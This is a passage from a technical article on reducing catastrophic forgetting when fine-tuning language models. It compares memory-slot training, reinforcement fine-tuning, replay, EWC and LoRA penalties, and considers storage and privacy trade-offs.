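where N is the number of batches in a sample of general text and n is how many of them used the slot. They used 1,000 such batches. A slot that appears in all of them scores zero, since log 1 = 0. One that appears in nine has its share multiplied by log(1,001/10), or about 4.6. The program trains only the highest-scoring slots, 500 of them in the main test.

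Lin and colleagues then taught the model 1,000 trivia facts, one after another. Its F1 score (the word overlap between its answers and the correct ones) on a separate set of questions fell by 11% of its original value. The drop was 89% with full fine-tuning and 71% with LoRA, and neither taught the model the new facts better.

Part of the memory model's advantage came from its optimiser. It used plain gradient descent, while the other two used AdamW, which had worked best for each. With AdamW throughout, the memory model still forgot less, but by a smaller margin. The scoring also reduced forgetting compared with picking the most-used slots without regard to general text. This shows the benefit of careful selection more clearly than the experiments with random weights did. The memory-model experiments did not include classification, and the method only works on a model that already has such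 a memory.

Reinforcement fine-tuning replaces the supervised training signal with a reward for picking the right label. Supervised training raises the correct label's score at a rate of 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that label. With a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, reinforcement fine-tuning raises it at an average rate of p(1 − p). When p is 1%, that rate is 0.0099, compared with 0.99 in supervised training.

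Smaller updates towards unfamiliar labels should disturb old tasks less, but they also slow learning. Many training programs rescale the rewards, which changes the size of the updates again. A fair comparison on classification would train both kinds of model to the same accuracy on the new task before measuring forgetting.

### Storage, adapters and data that nobody may keep

Replay often needs less storage than regularisation when the texts are short and the model is large, although Chen and colleagues' survey rates replay's storage needs as high and regularisation's as low. Kleiman and colleagues' 500 examples would take up about 300 kilobytes if each had a hundred words. EWC would need a copy of the model's weights, which for Qwen3-1.7B takes up 3.4 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, as well as the importance scores.

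Regularisation alone has become uncommon in large models, partly because of the computing resources it requires. Another reason, according to Lu and colleagues, is that the importance of each weight is hard to estimate reliably when there are billions of them. They prefer replay because it works on the data and combines easily with LoRA. Plain L1 and L2 penalties do not require this estimate of importance.

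Penalising only a low-rank update requires very little storage. For a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix, EWC on a rank-8 update needs about 0.4% as many importance scores as EWC on the whole matrix, and N-LoRA's L1 penalty needs none.

However, importance scores don't transfer from one low-rank pair to the next. In Zhang and colleagues' merged version, each task starts with new A and B matrices, but synaptic intelligence still uses the scores and anchor values of the old pair. The penalty therefore pulls the new update towards the previous one, which the model already contains. It still improved results on the two natural-language datasets, but that improvement can't have come from protecting the weights that the scores described. Penalising the combined matrix W + BA, as Song and colleagues did, avoids the mismatch but again requires storing a score for every weight.

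Penalties are most useful when nobody is allowed to keep a task's examples. Chen and colleagues list privacy among replay's unsolved problems. *Relative Parameter Importance in Task-Agnostic Replay-Free Continual Learning* (2026) tests a method without replay on statements therapy clients made about changing their behaviour. A clinic might have to delete such records after training. Generated replay avoids storing them, but a model can reproduce parts of its training text, so the generated examples may need the same protection as the originals.

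### Choosing a method

The right choice depends mainly on what is available when the next task arrives:

- If old examples can stay in storage, a few hundred to a few thousand of them are a sensible first choice. Replay helped most consistently in the comparisons above, and a penalty or averaging can supplement it.
- If the old data has gone but the model can write text, generated replay that matches the old model's predictions is the closest substitute. It takes extra computing, and an encoder such as BERT can't generate the texts in the same way.
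- If each text arrives with its task, as when separate departments use the same model, a frozen low-rank update per task rules out forgetting. Storage grows with the number of tasks, but slowly.
- If there are no old examples, no task labels and no computing to spare for generation, the options are a lower learning rate, averaging, or an L1 or L2 penalty. Averaging has the strongest recent results on text classification. An L1 penalty on a low-rank update stores the least.
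- If the main concern is general ability and not a particular earlier task, the anchor should be the original model. Matching its predictions on generated general text protects those abilities more directly than limiting the change in its weights.
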